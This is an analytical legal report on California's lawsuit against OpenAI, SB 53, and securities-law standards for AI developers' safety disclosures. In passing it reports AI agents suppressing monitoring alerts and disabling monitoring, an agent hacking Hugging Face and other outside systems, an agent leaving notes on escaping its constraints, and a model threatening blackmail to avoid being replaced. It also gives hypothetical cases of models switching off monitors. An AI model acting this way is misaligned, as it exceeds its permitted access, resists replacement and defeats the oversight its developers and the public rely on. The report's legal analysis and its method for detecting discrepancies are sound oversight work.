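Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These reports may help show that earlier assurances were wrong, but OpenAI also corrected the public account by publishing them. Customers who read the October report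 would have had little reason to believe that OpenAI's monitoring always worked.

### The figure of 80 incidents

Bonta has described the 80 cases in different ways. His complaint describes them as losses of control that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office, but his public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents".

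These descriptions mean different things. A loss of control might be an attack on another company or an agent that ignored an instruction and harmed nobody. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Someone who read only the public statement might imagine 80 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but the allegation in the complaint does not support that reading.

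The figure is also a poor measure of what OpenAI concealed. OpenAI had warned that its six September reports were incomplete, so readers would have expected more than six cases, though perhaps not more than 80. To show that the reports were misleading, California would need to know how many cases OpenAI had found by then and how serious they were.

Many of the cases may fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so the figure also does not mean that OpenAI failed to send Cal OES 80 incident reports.

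### OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month, and sued about seven weeks later. In the complaint, which refers to more than one subpoena, he accuses OpenAI of obstructing his office and refusing to give details about every incident it knows of.

According to the complaint, OpenAI had supplied a small amount of information that was already public, some blog posts that Bonta calls "self-serving", and a few dozen messages to outsiders with parts blacked out. Bonta says the messages contained only general accounts of selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to his office, the full scale of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered the office's "detailed questions".

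OpenAI denies this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not stonewalled.

Both sides' accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI could have given several briefings and still handed over few useful documents. Documents are more valuable for comparison with public claims because a briefing may leave no exact record of what the company said. The figure of 80 shows that OpenAI disclosed something significant, but the number alone does not identify which models were involved, when each incident happened or when staff discovered it.

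### What California wants the court to order

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company would have to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. According to IBTimes UK, the state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

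The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But for misleading statements, a court might instead count each communication to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. The total could therefore be far higher if OpenAI repeated an assurance in many messages to customers than if it made the assurance in a single blog post.

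A court order could matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might lead to better monitoring of agents or to a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that account from becoming public.

The nuisance claim does not depend on deception. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The court could accept that argument even if it dismissed every disputed assurance as puffery. It could also reject the argument and still find that OpenAI misled the public.

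### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

California does not appear to have made a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance, and the remedies that IBTimes UK lists do not include SB 53's penalty.

The suit could still rely on SB 53 indirectly. Because the UCL covers unlawful practices, Bonta could argue that OpenAI violated it by violating SB 53, without naming SB 53 in the caption. Press reports do not describe such an argument, but that is only weak evidence that the state is not making it, because reporters seldom list every law a complaint cites.

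If it is, the court might have to interpret SB 53's ban on false statements. The state would need to connect an assurance to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. OpenAI would presumably argue that SB 53's good-faith exception still applies when the state borrows the ban. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies would also be more serious if those policies included its frontier AI framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

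If the state relies only on general law, it can avoid those questions. It would not have to prove catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could not use the good-faith exception. But the result would reveal little about compliance with SB 53, because a court could rule for either side on whether OpenAI deceived its customers without deciding whether the company's filings to Cal OES were accurate.

A private plaintiff might also try to borrow SB 53 through the UCL. The developer would object that only the Attorney General can seek the SB 53 penalty, which suggests the legislature did not want private suits. The plaintiff could reply that they wanted their money back, not the penalty. Courts have often allowed plaintiffs to borrow laws that do not permit private suits, but the word "only" in SB 53 gives the developer a reasonable argument.

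### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has defended itself in statements to the press, mainly by pointing to its openness since the Hugging Face attack and to the same problem at other AI labs.

According to The Vanguard USA, Pusateri said that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Myrow adds that OpenAI says it has not found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California points to the June break-in at the Australian health statistics portal. The two positions are compatible, because a break-in can be serious without being as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

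The reply is most relevant to what the court should order. If OpenAI has already improved its monitoring and disclosures, it can argue that a broad order is unnecessary. But its efforts since July do not show that its earlier assurances were true.

The argument that other labs have the same problem has a similar weakness. If OpenAI knew the problem was common, a promise of secure testing would be harder to justify. A company that cannot reliably contain its models can avoid deceiving the public by disclosing this. The argument might still help OpenAI show that its testing met the industry's normal standards, or that nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably.

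Bonta alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he treats this as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could answer that it had informed the public of the danger through those same warnings. The strength of that defense depends on how specific the warnings were. Customers would not learn from a general warning that AI might help hackers that OpenAI's own test environment could fail.

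Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's known replies so far are statements to reporters, which do not commit it to a detailed legal defence.

### Florida's suit, the multistate letter and the FTC inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. It cites OpenAI's assurances to parents, as well as advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a family farm. According to the complaint, the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can give false information.

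Florida could disprove some of the advertising claims more easily than others. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" could pass as puffery. OpenAI's claim that its agent significantly surpassed human performance on realistic data science tasks can be checked, because OpenAI must have measured that performance.

Some of Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable is weak. The state cites a study in which several AI assistants made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. That figure does not measure ChatGPT alone, and answers about the news are a poor guide to how well ChatGPT keeps a farm's records.

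The allegations about private knowledge are more serious. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI's internal documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled safety staff. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation. The warnings could help Florida obtain penalties under its deceptive-practices act. They could matter even more to the fraud count, because fraud normally requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false. To connect the warnings to a deceptive statement, Florida must show that they concerned the same danger OpenAI told the public it had controlled.

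On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). In October, OpenAI responded to the suits over ChatGPT from Florida and other states, saying it had built protections for children and would continue to improve the model.

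Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they warn that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They cite press reports that an agent had earlier left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in previous tests. These reports are relevant to what OpenAI knew, but the attorneys general do not identify any public claim by OpenAI that the facts contradict.

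They do ask OpenAI to preserve records that could reveal one, including its internal reviews and public statements about the attack, any recommendations for extra safeguards, and materials about earlier intrusions. They also ask OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop internal tests in which it prompts models to carry out advanced cyberattacks. The letter is a warning and a request, so OpenAI would not violate consumer law merely by declining to stop the tests.

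The FTC is conducting a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The inquiry is not an accusation, but it could let the FTC compare what several companies say about similar tests. If one lab reports frequent losses of control to the FTC and another reports none, the difference may reflect how carefully each looked. The FTC could also examine unsafe testing as an unfair practice, without finding that anyone made a deceptive claim.

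### What general law covers and the AI statutes miss

General consumer law covers many statements that SB 53 does not. A developer that falsely claims its chatbot gives accurate medical advice, or that customer data stays private, may have misled customers about something important that is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Consumer law also applies to companies that have never trained a frontier model, and it allows penalties against smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 does not. In California, district attorneys and some city attorneys can also enforce the UCL, so a case does not depend on the Attorney General's priorities.

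SB 53 is more useful against a lie in a confidential filing. Suppose a developer tells Cal OES that its model never disabled the monitoring tool but admits in its system card that the model did. California would struggle to show that the filing was likely to deceive consumers, because the public has the truth, but it could argue that the filing violated SB 53's ban on false statements. It might then also sue under the UCL by treating that violation as an unlawful practice.

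SB 53 also applies when a large frontier developer leaves a failed catastrophic-risk test out of its transparency report, even if no customer would have cared about the test. The duty to report the test could also support a UCL claim over the omission, so a regulator that finds such an omission should check both laws.

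## Securities law on half-truths and undisclosed regulator communications

Securities law protects people who buy or sell a company's shares. For decades, American courts have decided when a company may stay silent about what it has told a regulator or what a regulator has told it. These decisions used to be mostly an analogy for specialist AI developers, because they were private companies. Since June 2026, two companies that build frontier models have sold shares to the public, so the decisions now apply to them directly.

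### AI developers with public shareholders

SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's offering in November was larger. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which describes a company's business, finances and risks before it offers shares to the public. It submitted the draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares. Anthropic filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It amended the filing on 2 November, sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,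 but has pared gains since* (2026).

OpenAI is still private. It has moved its planned offering to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion in the meantime, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports. The main federal rule against securities fraud also covers private sales, so it already applies to what OpenAI tells these investors about safety.

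The cover of Anthropic's registration statement has the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review such filings and sometimes compare them with a company's other statements, but a company cannot treat the staff's review as approval.

### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Investors who believe that a company misled them usually sue under one of two provisions.

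Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets a buyer of shares sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect. The buyer can also sue if the registration statement left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by proving that they took reasonable care.

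Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers false and misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. An investor suing under the rule must prove that the company intended to deceive or was reckless. The federal appeals courts accept recklessness as sufficient, though the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The complaint must also set out facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness, or the court will dismiss it before the investor can demand internal documents.

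A system card can fall under Rule 10b-5 even though the developer did not write it for investors. In a 1998 case against the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that detailed advertisements in medical journals could fall under the rule if market professionals used them to value the company's shares. Analysts have similar reason to read system cards, because a model's abilities and weaknesses affect its sales.

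| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 | SB 53's false-statement ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Registration statement | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities | Statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, their frameworks |
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Buyers and sellers; SEC | California Attorney General |
| Company's state of mind | Irrelevant | Intent or recklessness | Exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable |
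| Required fact left out | Covered if material | Covered only if it makes a statement misleading | Same, but the duty to publish a transparency report may cover it |
| Loss | Limited by the offer price | Investor must prove that the deception caused a loss; SEC need not | None required |

Suppose a listed developer told Cal OES in March that its model had switched off a monitoring tool, then claimed in its April system card that monitoring never stopped. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that someone responsible for the card knew about the episode or recklessly ignored it. If the people who wrote the card had never heard of the episode, the developer would have a better defence than under SB 53, where it would have to show that the claim was reasonable as well as honest. If the developer repeated the claim in a registration statement, their ignorance would not protect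 it under Section 11.

Anthropic's share price shows how Section 11 limits compensation. According to cash.ch's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch*, the shares briefly traded below the $83 offer price, at one point just under $74, and then recovered to almost half above it. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's registration statement was false. If it had been, an investor who paid $83 and sold at $74 could have claimed up to:

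$83 − $74 = $9 per share

An investor who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and sold at $74 would have lost $37.50 per share, but could also have claimed at most $9, because Section 11 damages exclude anything paid above the offer price. Anthropic could reduce either claim by proving that something else caused the fall. Even so, $9 on each of the 980 million shares would total about $8.8 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

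Many buyers would struggle to bring such a claim. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under Section 11 must have bought shares issued under the registration statement they challenge. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Someone who bought on the exchange might be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering rather than from an employee.

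The SEC can also sue under section 17(a) of the Securities Act, parts of which require only negligence. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges over its 737 MAX aircraft. After a fatal crash in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, an internal review had already identified a safety problem in a flight-control function, which Boeing was redesigning. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges, so the case is not a precedent, but it shows that the SEC will treat a public assurance about product safety as a statement to investors.

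### What investors would consider important

The usual test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which concerned a shareholder vote on selling TSC's assets. Shareholders complained that the company had omitted facts about the buyer's influence over it. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, partly because companies would then bury readers in trivial details.

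In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same test to Rule 10b-5. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was in talks with another company. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement missed the higher price. For an event that might not happen, the Court considered both its probability and its likely size.

A small chance that a developer will have to withdraw its best-selling model could therefore be material, while a near-certain fine of $1 million, the largest SB 53 penalty for one violation, might not be. That fine would be about 0.006% of Anthropic's $16.96 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The conduct behind the fine could still be material if it suggested that regulators might stop the company from selling a model or that customers might stop buying it.

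The Court also noted in *Basic* that a company can usually answer "no comment" without misleading anyone. A developer that refuses to discuss its monitoring faces much less legal risk than one that falsely denies a failure, unless a law requires it to disclose the failure.

A rare incident can be material too. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court rejected this argument because reasonable investors may act on weaker evidence. Under the same reasoning, two failures in thousands of tests of an AI system could also be material.

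### Omissions and opinions

*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) is the main authority on pure omissions. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulphur in shipping fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public filings. When it later announced a fall in storage contracts, its shares dropped about 41%. Investors argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

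The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required disclosure. The investors had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court contrasted that part of the rule with Section 11, which expressly covers required facts that a company leaves out.

Opinions need separate treatment because a developer can honestly believe its safeguards work and still be wrong. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the pharmacy company Omnicare had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare over payments from manufacturers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong.

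An opinion can mislead by omission, because readers expect it to have a reasonable basis. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government takes the opposite view, investors may have a claim. The Court also said that a company need not disclose every fact that cuts against its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts when more senior lawyers disagree.

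If a developer writes "We believe our monitoring is effective" after the AI Office has told it in confidence that the monitoring is inadequate, the statement might mislead investors, who would assume that no regulator had concluded the opposite. A routine question from the AI Office would matter much less, because officials can ask questions without having formed a view.

### Anthropic's registration statement and its system cards

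Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to describe risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). SpaceX used 38 pages (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A long risk section does not protect a company that describes an event as merely possible when it has already happened.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced such a claim after Google found in 2018 that a bug in its social network had exposed users' private data for years. Alphabet had earlier warned investors that problems of this kind could harm its business. After finding the bug, it reported no material change to its risks and did not mention the exposure. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the investors' claim to proceed because the warning could mislead readers into thinking the danger was still hypothetical.

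IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic told investors future models might show "behaviour resembling blackmail" to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. A reader comparing the two documents might suspect that Anthropic presented a known behaviour as a future possibility.

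The comparison does not show an inconsistency. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options, while the warning to investors concerned how more autonomous models might behave in the world. Anthropic had also published the test result more than a year before its offering, so the result was part of the total mix of information, whereas Alphabet's investors had no public account of the bug. The case would be different if Anthropic had told Cal OES that a model had threatened a real employee and then warned investors only that this might happen.

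Anthropic also warned that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems against a user's original intent, CBS News reports. An Anthropic model had already entered three outside organisations' systems without permission, as Anthropic disclosed in the summer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from AI autonomy. Anthropic therefore did not present the risk as purely hypothetical.

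Critics have objected more to the overall impression the company gives. The blog thezvi argues that Anthropic played down the danger in its registration statement and treated alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, mostly as an ordinary technical matter. But securities law does not prescribe how alarmed a company must sound, so an investor would need to identify a false or misleading sentence and explain why the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" did not correct the impression.

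On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while quietly abandoning commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the critics pointed to a February revision of the company's safety policy, which removed a promise to pause development on its own if safeguards were inadequate. Because the revised policy was public, investors could learn about the change before they bought shares. A securities claim would be stronger if Anthropic had kept the old promise in public and abandoned it in private, but the critics are not reported to allege that.

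On the day trading began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly made a new promise to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The statement came too late for a Section 11 claim over the registration statement, but Rule 10b-5 could apply if Amodei had not meant it. According to thezvi, Anthropic made clear in the registration statement that it would not slow frontier development alone. Amodei's promise is compatible with that, since a company can delay a model it considers unsafe without asking its rivals to slow down. cash.ch later reported that Anthropic had delayed a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

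None of these comparisons involves a confidential filing, because outsiders cannot see Anthropic's summaries to Cal OES.

### Two companies that kept FDA concerns private

Drug companies exchange confidential information with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for years before the agency decides whether to approve a drug. Investors have often sued after learning of concerns that a company had kept private. Two cases from 2016 had different results because the companies had said different things in public.

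*Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* concerned lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug that Arena was developing. In 2007 Arena told the FDA that rats given the drug had developed tumours. Arena believed that the tumours came from a hormonal process specific to rats and so did not indicate a danger to people. The FDA asked for regular updates and further work on that theory.

Arena did not tell investors about the rat tumours or the FDA's requests, but its executives expressed confidence in the drug's safety and approval and cited the animal studies as support. The share price fell about 40% in September 2010, when the FDA published documents describing the rat study.

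The lower court dismissed the investors' claim because it found no strong inference of intent or recklessness. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Arena's executives knew about the tumours and the FDA's interest in them, and they had chosen to use animal studies as evidence of safety. Arena might have been right about the hormonal theory, but investors could not judge it without knowing about the study. Arena later settled for about $24 million, so no jury decided the claim.

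*Tongue v. Sanofi* concerned Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug. The investors held rights that would pay out if the FDA approved the drug by 31 March 2014. Sanofi and its subsidiary Genzyme had tested Lemtrada in single-blind trials, in which patients knew which drug they were receiving but the people assessing them did not. The FDA had repeatedly told the companies of its concerns about this design and its preference for double-blind trials. It had also indicated that the results might be enough if the drug had a very large effect.

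The companies praised the results and predicted approval without disclosing the FDA's concerns. When the FDA published those concerns in November 2013, the rights lost more than 60% of their value. The FDA refused approval the next month, then approved the drug in November 2014, too late for the payout.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims. It applied *Omnicare* and found that the companies' optimism did not conflict with what the FDA had told them, because they could honestly believe the effect was large enough. They had not claimed that the FDA was satisfied with the trial design. Investors could also see that the trials were single-blind, and the FDA's preference for double-blind trials was public. The court expected sophisticated investors to understand that companies and the FDA discuss problems throughout the approval process.

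| | Arena | Sanofi |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Tumours in rats, and the FDA's requests about them | FDA's concerns about the trial design |
| Public statement | Confidence based partly on animal studies | Confidence in the results and in approval |
| Conflict | Arena cited animal studies but hid a bad one | The results could still satisfy the FDA |
| What investors could already find out | Nothing about the tumours | The trial design and the FDA's general preference |
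| Main issue on appeal | Intent or recklessness | Whether the statements were misleading |

The crucial difference between the cases is that Arena publicly relied on a body of evidence while withholding an unfavourable part of it. The decisions do not set a general rule on whether companies must disclose a regulator's concerns. Sanofi's success does not mean that its executives were more honest than Arena's, because the two appeals involved different legal issues.

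Most filings with Cal OES resemble Arena's rat study more than the FDA's comments to Sanofi, because they contain the developer's own findings. Suppose a developer tells investors that "our loss-of-control tests support releasing this model", but has told Cal OES that the model disabled a monitor in one test. Investors would have an argument like the one against Arena, because the developer cited the tests but withheld a bad result. The developer might be right that the failure does not matter outside the laboratory, but it should not present the tests as uniformly favourable.

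If a developer states that it expects a model to sell well in Europe, an unanswered technical question from the AI Office would not necessarily make the statement misleading. The statement would be harder to defend if the AI Office had told the developer it intended to restrict the model.

### Exxon's two carbon costs

New York's 2019 case against the oil company ExxonMobil shows the risk of relying on a simple difference between internal and public figures. The company had told investors that it planned for future climate policies by using a "proxy cost" of carbon emissions, which in developed countries rose to $60 per tonne in 2030 and $80 in 2040. The New York Attorney General alleged that Exxon used lower costs when it evaluated its own projects, and that for some Canadian oil-sands projects it counted only the costs that existing law imposed. The state argued that investors would wrongly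 believe Exxon had prepared for much stricter rules.

The state sued mainly under the Martin Act, New York's securities-fraud law, which does not require the state to prove intent or investor reliance. At the end of the trial, the state dropped its remaining fraud claims, which required more proof. Justice Barry Ostrager still ruled for Exxon on every claim he decided.

He accepted that the two figures measured different things. Exxon used the proxy cost to estimate how climate policies might affect worldwide demand for energy, and a separate estimate of greenhouse-gas costs for the expenses a particular project might face. A company can reasonably expect high carbon prices to reduce overall demand for oil without expecting every project to pay them.

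Ostrager also found that the alleged differences were not material. Investors would not have given much weight to assumptions about costs decades ahead, and the state had not shown that those assumptions significantly distorted Exxon's reported finances. The state had said it would call investors who had been misled, but no investor testified to having been misled. The state did not have to prove reliance, but such testimony could have helped it show that the figures mattered to investors.

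The judge stressed that he was deciding a securities case and was not excusing Exxon's contribution to climate change. The decision came from a trial court and relied heavily on the evidence, so it does not bind a court hearing an AI case.

An AI developer might similarly report a 98% detection rate in its system card and 70% in a filing. Both figures can be accurate if the first covers customer use and the second covers deliberate attempts by the model to evade the monitor. A regulator that compared only the percentages would repeat New York's mistake. But if the developer publicly presents the 98% as its result for deliberate evasion, it has attributed the figure to the wrong test, and Exxon's defence would not help.

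### Why Regulation FD is a poor comparison

Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", seems at first to prohibit AI developers from telling a regulator more than they tell the public. The SEC adopted it in 2000 to stop companies from giving important news to favoured investors before everyone else. If a company intentionally gives material non-public information to certain people, it must publish that information at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within 24 hours or before the next trading day begins.

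The rule covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, funds and shareholders who are likely to trade on what they learn, but not reports to a government agency acting as a regulator. So Anthropic does not have to publish a quarterly summary merely because it sent one to Cal OES.

Regulation FD addresses unequal access to information, while the state bans address false statements. A company can therefore break Regulation FD by telling only one fund manager something true. Telling everyone the same falsehood at the same time would not break it, although the company would face claims under other rules. Investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 for a breach of Regulation FD alone, so enforcement is largely left to the SEC.

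The regulation would matter if a listed developer told selected investors what it had told a regulator. Amazon and Google are a difficult case for Anthropic because each is both a business partner and a shareholder, with a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic may need to warn them about a security problem in a model they offer to customers. The regulation allows it to do so without publishing the warning if they expressly agree to keep it confidential.

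### Whether courts would read SB 53 the same way

SB 53 does not define "materially false or misleading". When a legislature borrows established legal language, courts often assume it intends the established meaning. A California court would therefore probably consult the securities decisions, although they do not bind it on the meaning of a state AI law.

The distinction between half-truths and pure omissions should transfer well to SB 53, because its ban requires a statement, as does the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue in *Macquarie*. If the ban covered every important omission, the separate duty to publish risk assessments would also have less purpose.

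Materiality is harder to transfer because securities law and SB 53 protect different readers. Investors want to know what might affect the value of their shares, while Cal OES and the public need to know about dangers to people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus because the first leaves out risks to everyone other than investors. Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, then fixes the problem cheaply. Investors might not care, but a public-safety official would. A developer should therefore not expect to defeat an SB 53 claim by showing that its share price did not move.

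A California court might also be less demanding of readers than the court was in *Sanofi*. Drug investors know that the FDA questions companies before it approves a drug. Cal OES does not approve models, and SB 53 is too new for readers to know what developers usually tell the agency. A customer would have little reason to suspect that a favourable system card conceals a failure described in a confidential summary. Specialists who read many system cards may be more cautious, so a court would have to decide whether to judge the card by a customer's understanding or a specialist's.

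*Omnicare* fits SB 53's good-faith exception fairly well. If a developer sincerely believes that its monitoring works but has ignored its own contrary tests, those tests could make the opinion misleading under *Omnicare* and show that it was unreasonable under SB 53. SB 53 and Section 11 may treat factual errors differently. If an engineer carefully calculates a detection rate but makes an understandable mistake, SB 53 might excuse the developer. Section 11 would not excuse it if the wrong figure was material and appeared in the registration statement.

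Because SB 53 does not require proof of a loss, the state would avoid the arguments about share prices that dominate many investor suits. It would still have to prove that the statement was materially false or misleading. New York failed to prove this against Exxon, even though it did not have to prove a loss either. California could argue that the legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, and the developer could reply that courts should read a law imposing penalties narrowly. Courts will probably keep the basic definition of a half-truth from securities cases but judge its importance by the risk to the public.

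## How a regulator can find a discrepancy

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the California Attorney General's suspicions. But an agency that already holds a developer's filings needs no extra power to compare them with its system cards, because the cards are public.

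### Comparing the documents claim by claim

A filing may be two pages long and a system card two hundred, so a reviewer who simply reads one after the other will miss things. It is more reliable to break both documents into claims:

1. Save dated copies of the system card, the framework and any corrections, because a developer can change a web page without notice.
2. Split each document into single claims.
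3. Label each claim with the model version, the use, the date of the test and the date the developer learned the result.
4. Match the claims that concern the same subject.
5. Mark every conflict and every reassuring silence.
6. Ask the developer to explain each one.
7. Record the answer, the evidence for it and the agency's decision.

A single claim is one that a single record could prove false. "Monitoring ran throughout testing and caught 98% of forbidden actions" contains two claims, one about when monitoring ran and one about how well it worked. The 98% figure could be correct even if monitoring was off for part of the testing.

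Developers often use internal names for unreleased models. Anthropic called one "Model 2" in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An agency should therefore ask each developer for a list that links its internal names to the models it has released. Without this list, the agency cannot tell whether a quarterly summary and a system card describe the same model.

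A reassuring silence occurs when the developer's card reports good results on a subject but omits a bad result on the same subject that appears in its filing. To find one, the reviewer takes each unmatched claim in the filing and looks for the place in the card where a reader would expect it. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| In the confidential filing | In the system card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
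| The model switched off the monitoring tool in March | Monitoring ran throughout our tests | Conflict, if "our tests" includes the work in March |
| The model failed two of nine loss-of-control tests | The model passed the seven loss-of-control tests below | Reassuring silence |
| Staff let the model work overnight without supervision | Nothing about internal use | Silence, but not a reassuring one |
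| Nothing about ways around the monitoring tool | An outside evaluator found a way around the tool | The filing may be incomplete |

Reviewers could easily overlook the last row because they will mostly be looking for facts that the developer hid from the public. If the card discloses more than the filing, the developer may have misled the agency.

### Where software helps

Software can split documents into claims, search for different descriptions of the same test and list the changes between two versions of a card. This will be easier with the machine-readable summaries that Illinois requires in transparency reports. California's SB 53 sets no format for such summaries, so an agency there may have to make them machine-readable itself.

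Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft of the company's August risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full when it could have published a more general account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not expand the report to address them.

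The trial is encouraging, but a regulator would have much less evidence. Cal OES has a short summary and a public card, but not the company's internal messages. It should avoid using a model made by the developer under review because of the conflict of interest and because Cal OES would have to keep the filing on a secure system.

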